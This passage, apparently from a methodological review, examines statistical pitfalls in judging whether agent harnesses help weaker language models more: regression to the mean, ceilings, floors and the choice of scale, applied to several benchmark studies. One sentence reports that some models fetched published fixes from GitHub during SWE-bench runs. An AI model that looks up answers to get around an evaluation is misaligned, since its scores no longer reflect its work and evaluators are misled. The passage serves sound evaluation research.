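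Starace's main statistic, the gap between a model's best and worst harness, has a larger bias. For three equally good harnesses, its expected value is 1.69 standard errors, or about 12 points when the standard error is 7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a leaderboard take each model's best result over several harnesses. This has the same weakness, and it favours models that people have tried in more harnesses. An evaluator can remove the bias by picking the best harness on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half, but a choice based on half the tasks is more likely to be wrong.

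### Telling noise from real convergence

None of this means that every negative slope is false. The slope of gain on baseline always equals the slope of final score on baseline minus one, because

Cov(F − B, B) / Var(B) = Cov(F, B) / Var(B) − 1.

If there were no measurement error and final scores had a slope of 0.7 on baseline scores, models 10 points apart in the minimal harness would be 7 points apart in the full one, and the gain would have a slope of −0.3 on the baseline. This is real convergence, which is what people mean when they say that weaker models gain more. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* uses this argument to defend research on stroke patients. It shows that regressing recovery on initial impairment and regressing outcome on initial score describe the same relation, so having the baseline on both sides does not by itself make the result spurious.

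For the same reason, plotting final scores instead of gains on the vertical axis does not remove the artefact. The baseline error then appears only on the horizontal axis, but it still flattens the fitted slope to λ(1 + β). Because a slope of 1 now means no relation between baseline and gain, we subtract 1 from the fitted slope, which gives the lemma's result again.

The least-squares slope of final score on baseline equals the correlation between the two scores multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* uses this formula to explain regression to the mean in trials without a control group. If final scores are as spread out as baselines, the slope of gain on baseline is r − 1, where r is the correlation between the two scores. This is negative unless the correlation is perfect. Chiolero and colleagues show that when the two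 scores are uncorrelated, baseline and gain have a correlation of −0.71. A benchmark so small that chance far outweighs the differences between models would produce a correlation close to that figure, which would look like strong evidence for the inverse relation.

Noise in the baseline is sometimes too small to explain an inverse relation. At temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues found that moving from their own minimal harness to the fuller R2E-Gym changed success rates from 16.4% to 22.3% for Qwen3-32B, from 20.4% to 19.2% for DeepSWE-preview, and from 63.8% to 35.4% for Devstral-2, the strongest of the three. The slope of gain on baseline is about −0.7. Chance error accounts for less than 0.01 of it, because the baselines span 47 points and the test used ten runs on 500 tasks. The relation is real, but it comes almost entirely from Devstral-2's large loss. That loss may simply reflect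 a poor match with R2E-Gym, so results from these three models are weak evidence about capability in general.

### Reducing the noise or moving it off the axis

The most direct remedy is to measure the baseline more precisely, but this can take many runs because error shrinks only with the square root of their number. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified requires about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Wang found that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their scores are treated as unrelated, and by about 8 points if they are compared question by question. If answers are also averaged over many samples, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Only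 more tasks, not more runs, can reduce the error that comes from which tasks happened to be chosen.

Using a capability index from other tasks removes the coupling, because the index's error does not enter the gain. By the lemma, the fitted slope tends to λ′β, where λ′ is the share of the index's variance that is not due to error. If the true slope is zero, the fitted slope also tends to zero, so noise in the index can hide a relation but not create one. This method requires a second set of tasks for every model, and the index may measure a different ability. In Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment, one model succeeded on 34% of telecom tasks but had an index of 78% from the other two domains.

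Splitting the data takes fewer resources. The researcher computes the gain from one part of the baseline runs and plots the score from the other part on the horizontal axis. Luck in individual runs then no longer affects both the gain and the plotted score, but luck in the choice of tasks still does if the two parts use the same tasks. Chiolero and colleagues similarly warn that repeated medical readings taken close together may have correlated errors. Splitting the tasks as well solves this problem but makes the plotted scores noisier. In the worked example, splitting 100 tasks into two halves of 50 would recover only two thirds of the true slope.

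Yang and Shi simulated these options before running their experiment. They generated 400 studies for each true slope. Each study had 18 combinations of model and domain, with 50 tasks and three runs per task. The table shows how often the 95% confidence interval for the slope was entirely below zero.

| Horizontal axis | No true slope | True slope −0.10 | True slope −0.20 | True slope −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
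| Model's own baseline | 20% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Split runs | 7% | 35% | 80% | 97% |
| Index from other domains | 7% | 37% | 74% | 94% |

The naive method reported an inverse relation in a fifth of the studies where there was none. It also detected real inverse relations more often than the two safer methods, but partly because the bias that causes its false alarms also pushes its estimates of real slopes further below zero. The safer methods both missed a modest true slope of −0.10 about two-thirds of the time. Their false-alarm rate was 7%, still above the 2.5% that a well-calibrated interval would give in this direction.

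The simulation also understated the scatter in real data, because it included chance variation between tasks but not the tendency of a model to be good in one domain and poor in another. In the actual experiment, the variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what task sampling alone would produce. The slope was −0.55 with the model's own baseline on the axis, −0.44 with split runs and −0.41 with the index. Coupling would produce this order, but all three intervals included zero, and the interval for the index was about twice as wide as that for split runs.

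### Correcting the slope afterwards

Other methods work with the two scores a study already has. In 1962 the statistician Oldham proposed comparing the change with the average of the first and second measurements instead of with the first alone. For a harness study, the covariance is

Cov(F − B, (F + B)/2) = (Var(F) − Var(B)) / 2,

so the method really tests whether the final scores are more or less spread out than the baselines. If chance error adds equally to both variances, it cancels. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, another contribution to the stroke debate, prefers to report the ratio of the two variances directly, together with the correlation between the scores.

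Success rates do not quite meet the condition of equal error, because binomial noise shrinks as the rate moves away from 50%. If a harness raises every model by 30 points from an average of 50%, Oldham's method gives a false slope of about −0.07 with 50 tasks, which is still much closer to zero than −0.33. A larger problem is that harnesses may suit some models better than others for reasons unrelated to capability. These differences spread out the final scores and can conceal convergence. If true baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points and the true slope is −0.3, idiosyncratic gains with a standard deviation of about 7 points would make the baseline and final variances equal, and the method would give a slope of zero.

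An errors-in-variables correction estimates the noise and removes its effect from the slope. The version that Blomqvist published in 1977 is

corrected slope = (fitted slope + k) / (1 − k),

where k is the share of the baseline variance that is error, or 1 − λ. In the 50-task example, k is one third, and the correction turns −0.33 into zero. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated records of 500 children's body mass index, in which they knew the true relation between starting value and growth. The naive correlation was always too low, and Oldham's method was off in most scenarios. Blomqvist's correction was right on average, provided that k was accurate. Some statisticians object that it does not deal with regression to the mean caused by real differences in how individuals change, but it held up in these simulations when the researchers increased those differences. Part of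 the disagreement is about the question being asked. Blomqvist's formula estimates how the gain depends on the true baseline, and Oldham's method tests whether scores draw together.

Harness studies need an accurate k. Repeated runs are a safer source for it than the binomial formula, which needs no extra runs but overstates the harmful error when both harnesses run the same tasks. Suppose that luck between runs is the only error that matters, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points on 50 tasks, so that the false slope is −0.18. Taking the error variance from the binomial formula would set k at 0.41 instead of 0.18. The "corrected" slope would then be +0.38, a larger false relation in the opposite direction.

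More elaborate corrections include SIMEX, in which the analyst adds artificial noise to the data in known steps, records how the slope changes, and extrapolates back to its value with no noise. Guolo found that SIMEX worked in every scenario tested, though with larger standard errors. A likelihood method, which explicitly models the distribution of true baselines, failed to produce a usable answer in about 15% of simulations when there were 10 trials that varied little beyond what their baselines explained.

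A mixed model treats each AI model's true baseline and true gain as a pair drawn from a common distribution. It estimates the correlation between them directly from the counts of successes, usually in log-odds. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* fits such a model to a set of heart-attack trials and obtains a correlation of −0.77 between baseline risk and treatment effect. For a crossed harness study, the mixed model would also need a term for each task's difficulty, since the harnesses share tasks. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*, warn that models with exact binomial errors can fail to converge when there are few trials.

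Dividing the gain by the baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, shows that the usual test gives misleading results for percentage changes too. As measurement error grew, Tu's replacement test produced more false positives and detected fewer real relations.

Harness studies tend to have many tasks and few models. Even the ten models that Hu and colleagues tested are too few to make most of these corrections reliable, so it is better to keep the baseline noise out of the horizontal axis. The outside index they used does this as long as it does not reuse their baseline runs. With so few models, though, only a steep slope would stand out from the scatter.

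## Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

Headroom limits the gain even when the scores contain no chance error, since a model at 95% can gain at most 5 points. If a harness lets every model solve half of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it adds 45 points at a baseline of 10%, 25 points at 50% and 2.5 points at 95%. Weaker models gain more points, and the slope of gain on baseline is −0.5, even though the harness halves every model's failures. The same limit applies when a stronger model writes the harness, as in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where the target model's baseline left about half of the scale available for improvement.

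### Ceilings below 100%

Some benchmark tasks reject correct work, which puts the real ceiling below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They judged 59.4% of these to be so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. If no model could pass the flawed tasks, of which there are about 82, the ceiling would be about 84%.

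Faulty tests make a harness look less effective than it is, especially on the strongest models, because they lower the highest score a model can reach. A harness that lifts a model from 74% to 79% removes 19% of its failures if that ceiling is 100%, but about half of its avoidable failures if the ceiling is 84%. For a model that rises from 20% to 36%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 84% raises the share only from 20% to 25%.

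Models can exceed the lower ceiling, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which release of the software had introduced it. A model that has seen a project during training can thus have a higher ceiling than one that hasn't.

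OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, yet the best models already pass 80.3%. This is partly because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks and found other flaws in roughly another 25%. The best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of the tasks with other flaws too. Because these flaws can make scores too high or too low, nobody knows how much headroom a strong model has left.

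Question-and-answer benchmarks have a similar problem with wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how benchmark makers finalize the labels at release and others copy them into later benchmarks, errors included. Of the questions its statistical method flagged as suspicious, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. When a question is mislabelled, a harness that leads a model to give the right answer instead of the keyed one lowers the model's score.

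Wang and Huang conclude that a ceiling on some tasks can by itself make a harness's advantage seem to shrink as models grow. With the strongest of the four small models they tested, Mingbird and a rival harness called goose both scored 1.000 on eight of the eighteen tasks, so Mingbird's lead could come only from the other ten.

### Floors

At the bottom of the scale, a harness may improve a model's work without changing its score. Wang and Huang's checker reads only the files that a run leaves behind, so a run that leaves none of the required files scores zero whether the model had nearly finished or never begun. This happened in 127 of 357 usable runs. The share was 6% with Mingbird but 69% with mini-SWE-agent, whose reply format the small models could not reliably follow. Mini-SWE-agent's score stayed near the floor at every model size, so the gap between the best and worst harness grew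 with model size simply because the best harness's score rose.

All-or-nothing scoring also creates floors. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest, and gives credit only for the exact set. Suppose a model finds each of the 15 with a probability of 0.7, independently, and never names a wrong memo. It gets the whole set right 0.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.8 the score is 3.5%, with 0.9 it is 21%, and with 1.0 it is 100%. A harness that adds 0.1 to the probability therefore raises the score by 3 points for a model that starts at 0.7, 17 points for one at 0.8 and 79 points for one at 0.9. This kind of scoring shows larger gains for stronger models, which is the opposite of a ceiling's effect.

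### One constant effect on several scales

Log-odds avoid the limits at 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. In the table below, a harness adds exactly 1 to every model's log-odds. Relative gain is the gain divided by the baseline, and the last column is the gain as a share of headroom.

| Baseline | With harness | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of failures removed |
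|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 | 163% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 13 | 132% | 15% |
| 30% | 54% | 24 | 79% | 34% |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% | 46% |
| 70% | 86% | 16 | 23% | 55% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 7% | 61% |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1% | 63% |

A model that starts at 38% gains the most percentage points, rising to 62%. In general, a harness that adds d to the log-odds of success gives the largest gain in points to a model whose baseline log-odds are −d/2.

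This harness raises the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model, yet a researcher could use it to support any of the three accounts of how capability affects gain. Relative gain falls steadily as the baseline rises, as the substitution account predicts. The share of failures removed rises steadily, which looks like complementarity. The gain in points rises and then falls, which looks like a threshold. Because the effect in log-odds is constant, none of these patterns shows that strong and weak models use the harness differently.

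The choice of models can affect the result in the same way as the choice of scale. If a study's models all had baselines between 50% and 90%, the gain would fall from 23 points to 6 as the baseline rose, and the relation would look inverse. With baselines from 2% to 30%, the gain would rise from 3 points to 24, and the relation would look positive. Harder tasks lower the baselines just as weaker models do, which could explain part of the contrast Hu and colleagues found between issue repair and newer, more complex coding tasks. Researchers can guard against this mistake by including models from both halves of the scale and comparing the results with the curve that a constant log-odds effect would produce.

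### Which question each scale answers

A gain in percentage points is the number of extra tasks completed per hundred with the harness, which is usually what matters to a developer choosing where to install it.

Relative gain matters when someone can keep retrying until the model succeeds and can recognise a success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten independent attempts on average, and at 23% it needs just over four. A model with a high baseline already needs few attempts, so a harness can't save many. Relative gain is undefined when the baseline is zero.

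The share of failures removed is more useful to someone who has to fix the model's mistakes. An improvement from 90% to 96% is 6 points, but it cuts the repair work by more than half.

Log-odds help with the scientific question of whether a harness helps some models more than we would expect from the limits of the scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulated example in which two causes multiply each other's effects. A standard regression shows a significant interaction between them, but the interaction disappears when the regression uses the logarithm of the outcome.

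The better scale depends on the purpose. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the combined figure would be 221, so on that scale the two causes seem to weaken each other. If they added, it would be about 31, and the difference between 31 and 43 could be due to chance. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special campaign against smoking. The additive scale was right for this question because it shows how many cases a campaign would prevent.

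No change of scale can remove an interaction in which the effect changes sign. In another of their examples, a type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. If a harness truly raises one model's success rate and lowers another's, the two models respond differently on every scale in this section.

Log-odds can understate a harness's effect when a study computes them from an average score. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a harness adds 1 to the log-odds of each task. The average score rises from 50% to 60%, an increase of only 0.39 in log-odds. The same harness can therefore seem weaker on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. Starace reduced this problem on GAIA by fitting a logistic model to individual answers, with a separate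 difficulty for each question.

### LongHarness Bench

Pham and colleagues tested five models on long documents and collections of code, each small enough to fit in a single prompt. Besides the memo task, they used three others. In the first, the model must find the five people out of 160 who meet several conditions, using evidence scattered across many documents. In the second, it must follow an eight-step computation through 320 shuffled records. In the third, it must find the five pairs of equivalent programs among 200. All four tasks give credit only for an exact answer.

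Each model answered directly, with the whole text in its prompt, and also worked in four harnesses. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent gave it files and a command line. RLM let it split the text and send the pieces to further model calls. ReAct gave it tools that search by meaning. The table shows average accuracy across the four tasks, in percent.

| Model | Direct | RLM | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | ReAct |
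|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 42.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60.0 | 53.5 | 40.5 | 68.0 | 43.0 |

Pham and colleagues compare four of the models, using each one's best harness, and conclude that weaker models "tend to gain more from harnesses". They leave out Kimi-K2.6, which never scored above 1.5%. The next table shows the gains from the best harness on each scale.

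| Model | Baseline to best | Points | Relative gain | Share of failures removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% to 1.5% | 1.5 | undefined | 1.5% | undefined |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% to 38.5% | 38.5 | undefined | 38.5% | undefined |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% to 42.5% | 33 | 347% | 36% | 1.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% to 25% | 15 | 150% | 17% | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60% to 68% | 8 | 13% | 20% | 0.35 |

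GLM-5.3 gained more than GPT-5.6-sol on every scale, so the limits of the percentage scale do not explain that difference. Qwen3.8-27B also gained more than GPT-5.6-sol on both scales that can include it. Whether Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5.6-sol improved more depends on the scale. Gemini was ahead in points, relative gain and log-odds, but GPT-5.6-sol removed a slightly larger share of its failures.

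A common way to get log-odds for a score of zero is to add 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures. Every task score in the study is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per task, or 200 in all. On that assumption, Kimi-K2.6 went from zero successes to three, for an adjusted gain of 1.96, while GLM-5.3 solved 66 more problems, for an adjusted gain of 1.93. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 raises Kimi-K2.6's gain to 3.45. So for a model at the floor, the log-odds gain depends mostly on an arbitrary constant.

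Baseline predicted gain poorly among the weaker models. Four of them started between 0% and 10%, and their gains ranged from 1.5 to 38.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.6 had the same baseline, but their gains were at opposite ends of that range. Two models that both score zero can differ greatly in what they can do once they have files and a command line. The evidence that gain falls at higher baselines therefore comes from a single model, GPT-5.6-sol.

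Even for that one model, the gain depended heavily on the benchmark. Pham and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol on 50 problems from each of two older long-document benchmarks. Its baselines were 64% on OOLONG-Synth and 62% on LongBench-v2, close to the 60% here, but its best harness added 22 points on the first and 6 on the second.

### Choosing the best harness afterwards

Pham and colleagues chose each model's best harness after seeing the scores, which tends to inflate the gains. With 200 problems, GPT-5.6-sol's 8-point gain has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points before accounting for that choice. Choosing the best harness separately for each task also changes the comparison, because GPT-5.6-sol then gains 16 points and Qwen3.8-27B gains 40, which removes 40% of each model's failures.

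Comparing models in the same harness avoids this kind of selection. In mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B each gained 33 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash 15, GPT-5.6-sol 8 and Kimi-K2.6 0.5. The other three harnesses lowered GPT-5.6-sol's average score by 6.5 to 19.5 points and lowered no other model's average. This looks like a reversal of sign, which no change of scale can remove, so it also looks like strong evidence that harnesses help weaker models more.

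Much of that contrast may be due to the floor. A harness cannot lower a score of zero, and the four weaker models scored zero in 13 of their 16 direct tests. For example, OpenCode cut GPT-5.6-sol from 44% to 0% on the program pairs, but the other models already scored zero there without a harness. When a weaker model scored above zero in the direct test, a harness lowered its score in 7 of 12 comparisons. Harnesses lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score in 12 of 16, including all four on the search for people. The strongest model was therefore harmed somewhat more often, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the averages.

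The size of the effect also depended on whether the harness suited the task. On the memos, GPT-5.6-sol in mini-SWE-agent collected the facts into a table and checked them with a script, which raised its accuracy from 44% to 100%. In OpenCode, it often reread the memos or used separate model calls to check them, and scored 10%. OpenCode did help GPT-5.6-sol on the computation records, but the baseline of 94% left little room for improvement. The score rose to 96%, which probably reflects one extra problem solved. With the same harness and task, GLM-5.3 rose from 38% to 84%, a larger gain on all four scales.

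The token limit and the reasoning effort settings may have affected the weaker models in particular. Each problem had a budget of 3 million tokens, counted over all model calls. Gemini 3.8 Flash used more than 2.5 million input tokens on average in 13 of its 16 combinations of harness and task, so many of its runs probably hit the limit. A larger budget might have raised its gain. Qwen3.8-27B ran at medium reasoning effort, while three of the other models ran at high effort. More effort might have lifted its baseline above zero and either raised or lowered its gain.

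### A correlation examined by its own author

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a similar correlation with baseline and examined what might have caused it. The study measured how often six models gave safe answers rather than task success, but the statistical problem is the same. One of its harnesses, map-reduce, has a model divide a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the results. Map-reduce lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 points.

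Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, scores tended to fall more or rise less under map-reduce when the baseline was higher (rank correlation −0.41, p = 0.0495). Gringras points out that the baseline is also used to calculate the change, that the analysis had no independent measure of the baseline, and that bounded scores have unequal room to rise and fall.

Coupling can explain little of the correlation, because each score is based on roughly 500 to 800 answers and the baselines are widely spread. Unequal room for improvement is harder to rule out as an explanation. The p-value is also weak evidence, since it is barely below 0.05 and the 23 combinations share the same six models and four benchmarks.

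Gringras also considers variance compression, the tendency of scores near either limit to vary less. It can help make high scores look more stable, but it does not determine whether a harness raises or lowers the average. Gringras concludes that measuring its contribution would require a model of how the effect depends on the baseline, which the study did not fit.

Random guessing could also contribute. The part of map-reduce that answers the separate questions usually does not receive the multiple-choice options. If this turned a tenth of the answers into random picks among four options, a model at 90% would lose 6.5 points, a model at 25% would lose nothing, and a model at 11% would gain 1.4. Gringras did not test this explanation, but did run a version of map-reduce that restored the options on two benchmarks. That version recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for a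 fifth, Llama 4.

Map-reduce reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinion, in some models and increased it in others. Llama 4's rate of independent answers rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 49.0% to 32.2%. No choice of scale can remove this difference in direction. But the direction did not consistently depend on the baseline. GPT-5.2, which had the second-highest baseline of the five models tested, improved by 3.3 points, and DeepSeek V3.2, with a lower baseline, fell by 4.2 points.

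## Experiments that swap harnesses on coding tasks

A harness swap runs the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses. Repeating the swap with models of different strength gives a crossed design. Coding tasks suit this design because test suites can grade the work automatically.

### Ten models in two harnesses

Hu and colleagues replaced mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode for five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, using 300 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Among the Qwen models, weaker models generally gained more from OpenCode. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed fairly smoothly from 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest, to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Across the DeepSeek family, the gain rose and then fell. It was small for DeepSeek-R1 and largest for models in the middle of the family, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two harnesses scored 34.3%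 and 33.7%, a difference of two tasks.

Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the nature of issue repair, which follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions in a few files, so a strong model can manage it with a command line alone. They attribute the DeepSeek peak to a threshold, and the run records partly support this explanation. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-R1 stopped after 9 steps on average, while V3.1 took 75 and V3.2 took 89. The Qwen records are harder to interpret, because the strongest model used OpenCode's tools the most but gained the least from them. Every Qwen model took 36 to 38 steps in OpenCode, but the average number of tool calls rose from 40 with the weakest model to 72 with the strongest.

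Hu and colleagues report no reruns, confidence intervals or significance tests, so we have to estimate the sampling error. When two harnesses attempt the same N tasks and their outcomes differ on n of them, the standard error of the difference in success rates is roughly √n / N. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that a harness swap typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, outcomes would differ on 39 of 300 tasks, and the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points.

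| SWE-bench Pro result | Size | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode's lead with Qwen3-Max | 6.0 points | 2.1 |
| OpenCode's lead with Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 points | 2.1 |
| OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 2.1 |
| Narrowing from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max | 3.3 points | 2.9 |

OpenCode's lead with the weakest Qwen model is probably real, but the experiment gives little evidence that OpenCode helped this model more than the stronger one. The narrowing of the lead is not distinguishable from chance, and fitting a line through all five Qwen models would only reduce its standard error to about 2.6 points.

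### Where the strongest models gained

The other two benchmarks showed the opposite pattern. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a compiled program and must write source code from scratch that reproduces its behavior. In GitTaskBench, it must complete a practical task using an existing code repository. On 70 ProgramBench programs, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did consistently better in OpenCode. On all 54 GitTaskBench tasks, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models. Hu and colleagues conclude that a complex harness amplifies a model's capability on open-ended work, because only a capable model can use the extra workflow.

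These samples are too small to locate a turning point. If two harnesses had different outcomes on 13% of the GitTaskBench tasks, or seven tasks, the same harness would have to succeed on all seven for the difference to be statistically significant. This calculation doesn't apply to ProgramBench, because Hu and colleagues report those results as the share of tests passed. But if the difference between harnesses had a standard deviation of 40 points across the 70 programs, the standard error would be 4.8 points, so a weaker model could have gained several points from OpenCode without the gain being detectable.

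The gains of the strongest models are better established, because Hu and colleagues also ran Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 200 programs.

| ProgramBench score, 200 programs | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

OpenCode added 8.8 and 7.3 points here. Under the same assumption about variation between programs, the standard error is 2.8 points, so both gains are larger than chance would explain. The same two models had gained only 2.7 and 0.6 points from OpenCode on issue repair. A strong model that gains little from a full harness on one kind of coding task can therefore still benefit from it on another.

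To find out which parts helped, Hu and colleagues added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Subagents written for this benchmark raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. These subagents examined the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new one and reviewed the result. General-purpose subagents for requirements, design and testing lowered both scores. Compressing the history also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, possibly because it discarded requirements that the model needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 and 6.2 points.

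In the records, models using mini-SWE-agent often ran the original program far too many or too few times before they began to write, and the useful parts of the harness corrected this. When rebuilding the command-line tool jq, the agent made 133 trial runs and passed 25% of the tests. With all the added parts, it made 43 and passed 68%. For the calendar program calcurse, the added parts raised the number of trial runs from 3 to 45 and the pass rate from 62% to 75%. So even the strongest models in the study judged poorly when to stop exploring, and the harness made up for some of that. This is substitution, although the overall pattern looks like amplification. Hu and colleagues didn't run these component tests on a weaker model, so nobody knows whether it would have gained more or less from the same correction.

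The step limit may also have favoured OpenCode. Hu and colleagues cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. In their repair runs, a Qwen model made about one tool call per step in mini-SWE-agent but up to two in OpenCode, so the same number of steps can allow more work in OpenCode. However, Qwen3.7-Max averaged 104 steps per program in mini-SWE-agent, so the limit probably affected only its longest runs.

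### Comparing a swap with a rerun

Liu and Han, of Shandong University, asked whether changing the harness alters a score more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. The system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han also cut off the agents' web access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts in early runs.

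All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted most of the rest. The table below shows how many points each of the other harnesses added or removed relative to mini-SWE-agent. Where runs on the 45 hardest tasks were repeated, the figures use their average.

| Model | Baseline, 45 hardest tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode | Baseline, other tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
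| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31% | −8 | −7 | 72% | −1.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39% | +5 | −4 | 79% | −1.4 | −9.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | +3 | −2 | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46% | +7 | +14 | 82% | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 0 | −7 | | | |
| HY4-Preview | 56% | −3 | −6 | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | −1 | +2 | 93% | +2.0 | +0.3 |

The results show no sign that weaker models gain more from a harness. On the hardest tasks, the weakest model lost about as much as any other in OpenCode and more than any other in Claude Code. On the larger set, the two weaker models did worse in both of the fuller harnesses, and the two stronger ones did slightly better. Noise in the baseline would tend to make weaker models appear to gain more, so it cannot have produced this result.

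A line fitted to the seven models on the hardest tasks has a slope of −0.02 for Claude Code (95% interval about −0.4 to +0.3) and +0.10 for OpenCode (about −0.4 to +0.6). With only seven models and 45 tasks, these intervals are too wide to rule out a moderately steep inverse relation.

The average differences between harnesses are more precise than the differences for single models. Across the four models on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For single models, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

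Repeating a run changed about as many outcomes as changing the harness. On the hardest tasks, each typically switched 13% of the results between pass and fail, while changing the model switched 26%. If a harness suited particular tasks, its advantage on those tasks should reappear in a second run. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found twelve cases in which exactly one of two harnesses passed the task in each run. The same harness passed both times in five of those cases, and a different one passed the second time in the other seven.

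A single run could still have suggested a harness effect that was not significant over two runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run of the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

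Some differences held up, but they depended on the pairing of model and harness. OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come largely from a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit that limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. On this task set, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han reran 73 of the affected tasks twice with a higher limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, an increase that could still be due to chance. Because the deficit reflects one OpenCode setting and how much Qwen3.8-27B writes, it isn't evidence about whether weaker models need a harness.

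Visible failures can also exaggerate how much a missing harness feature reduces task success. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B the history outgrew the model's context window in 11 of 45 attempts at the hardest tasks. The other two harnesses lost at most one attempt this way. But they failed most of those tasks too, so the model would probably have failed them even if the history had fit.

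Liu and Han also removed parts from Claude Code. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell changed Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hardest tasks by at most one task. This fits the idea that a strong model can work around a missing part, but they didn't repeat the test with a weaker model to check whether strength was the reason.

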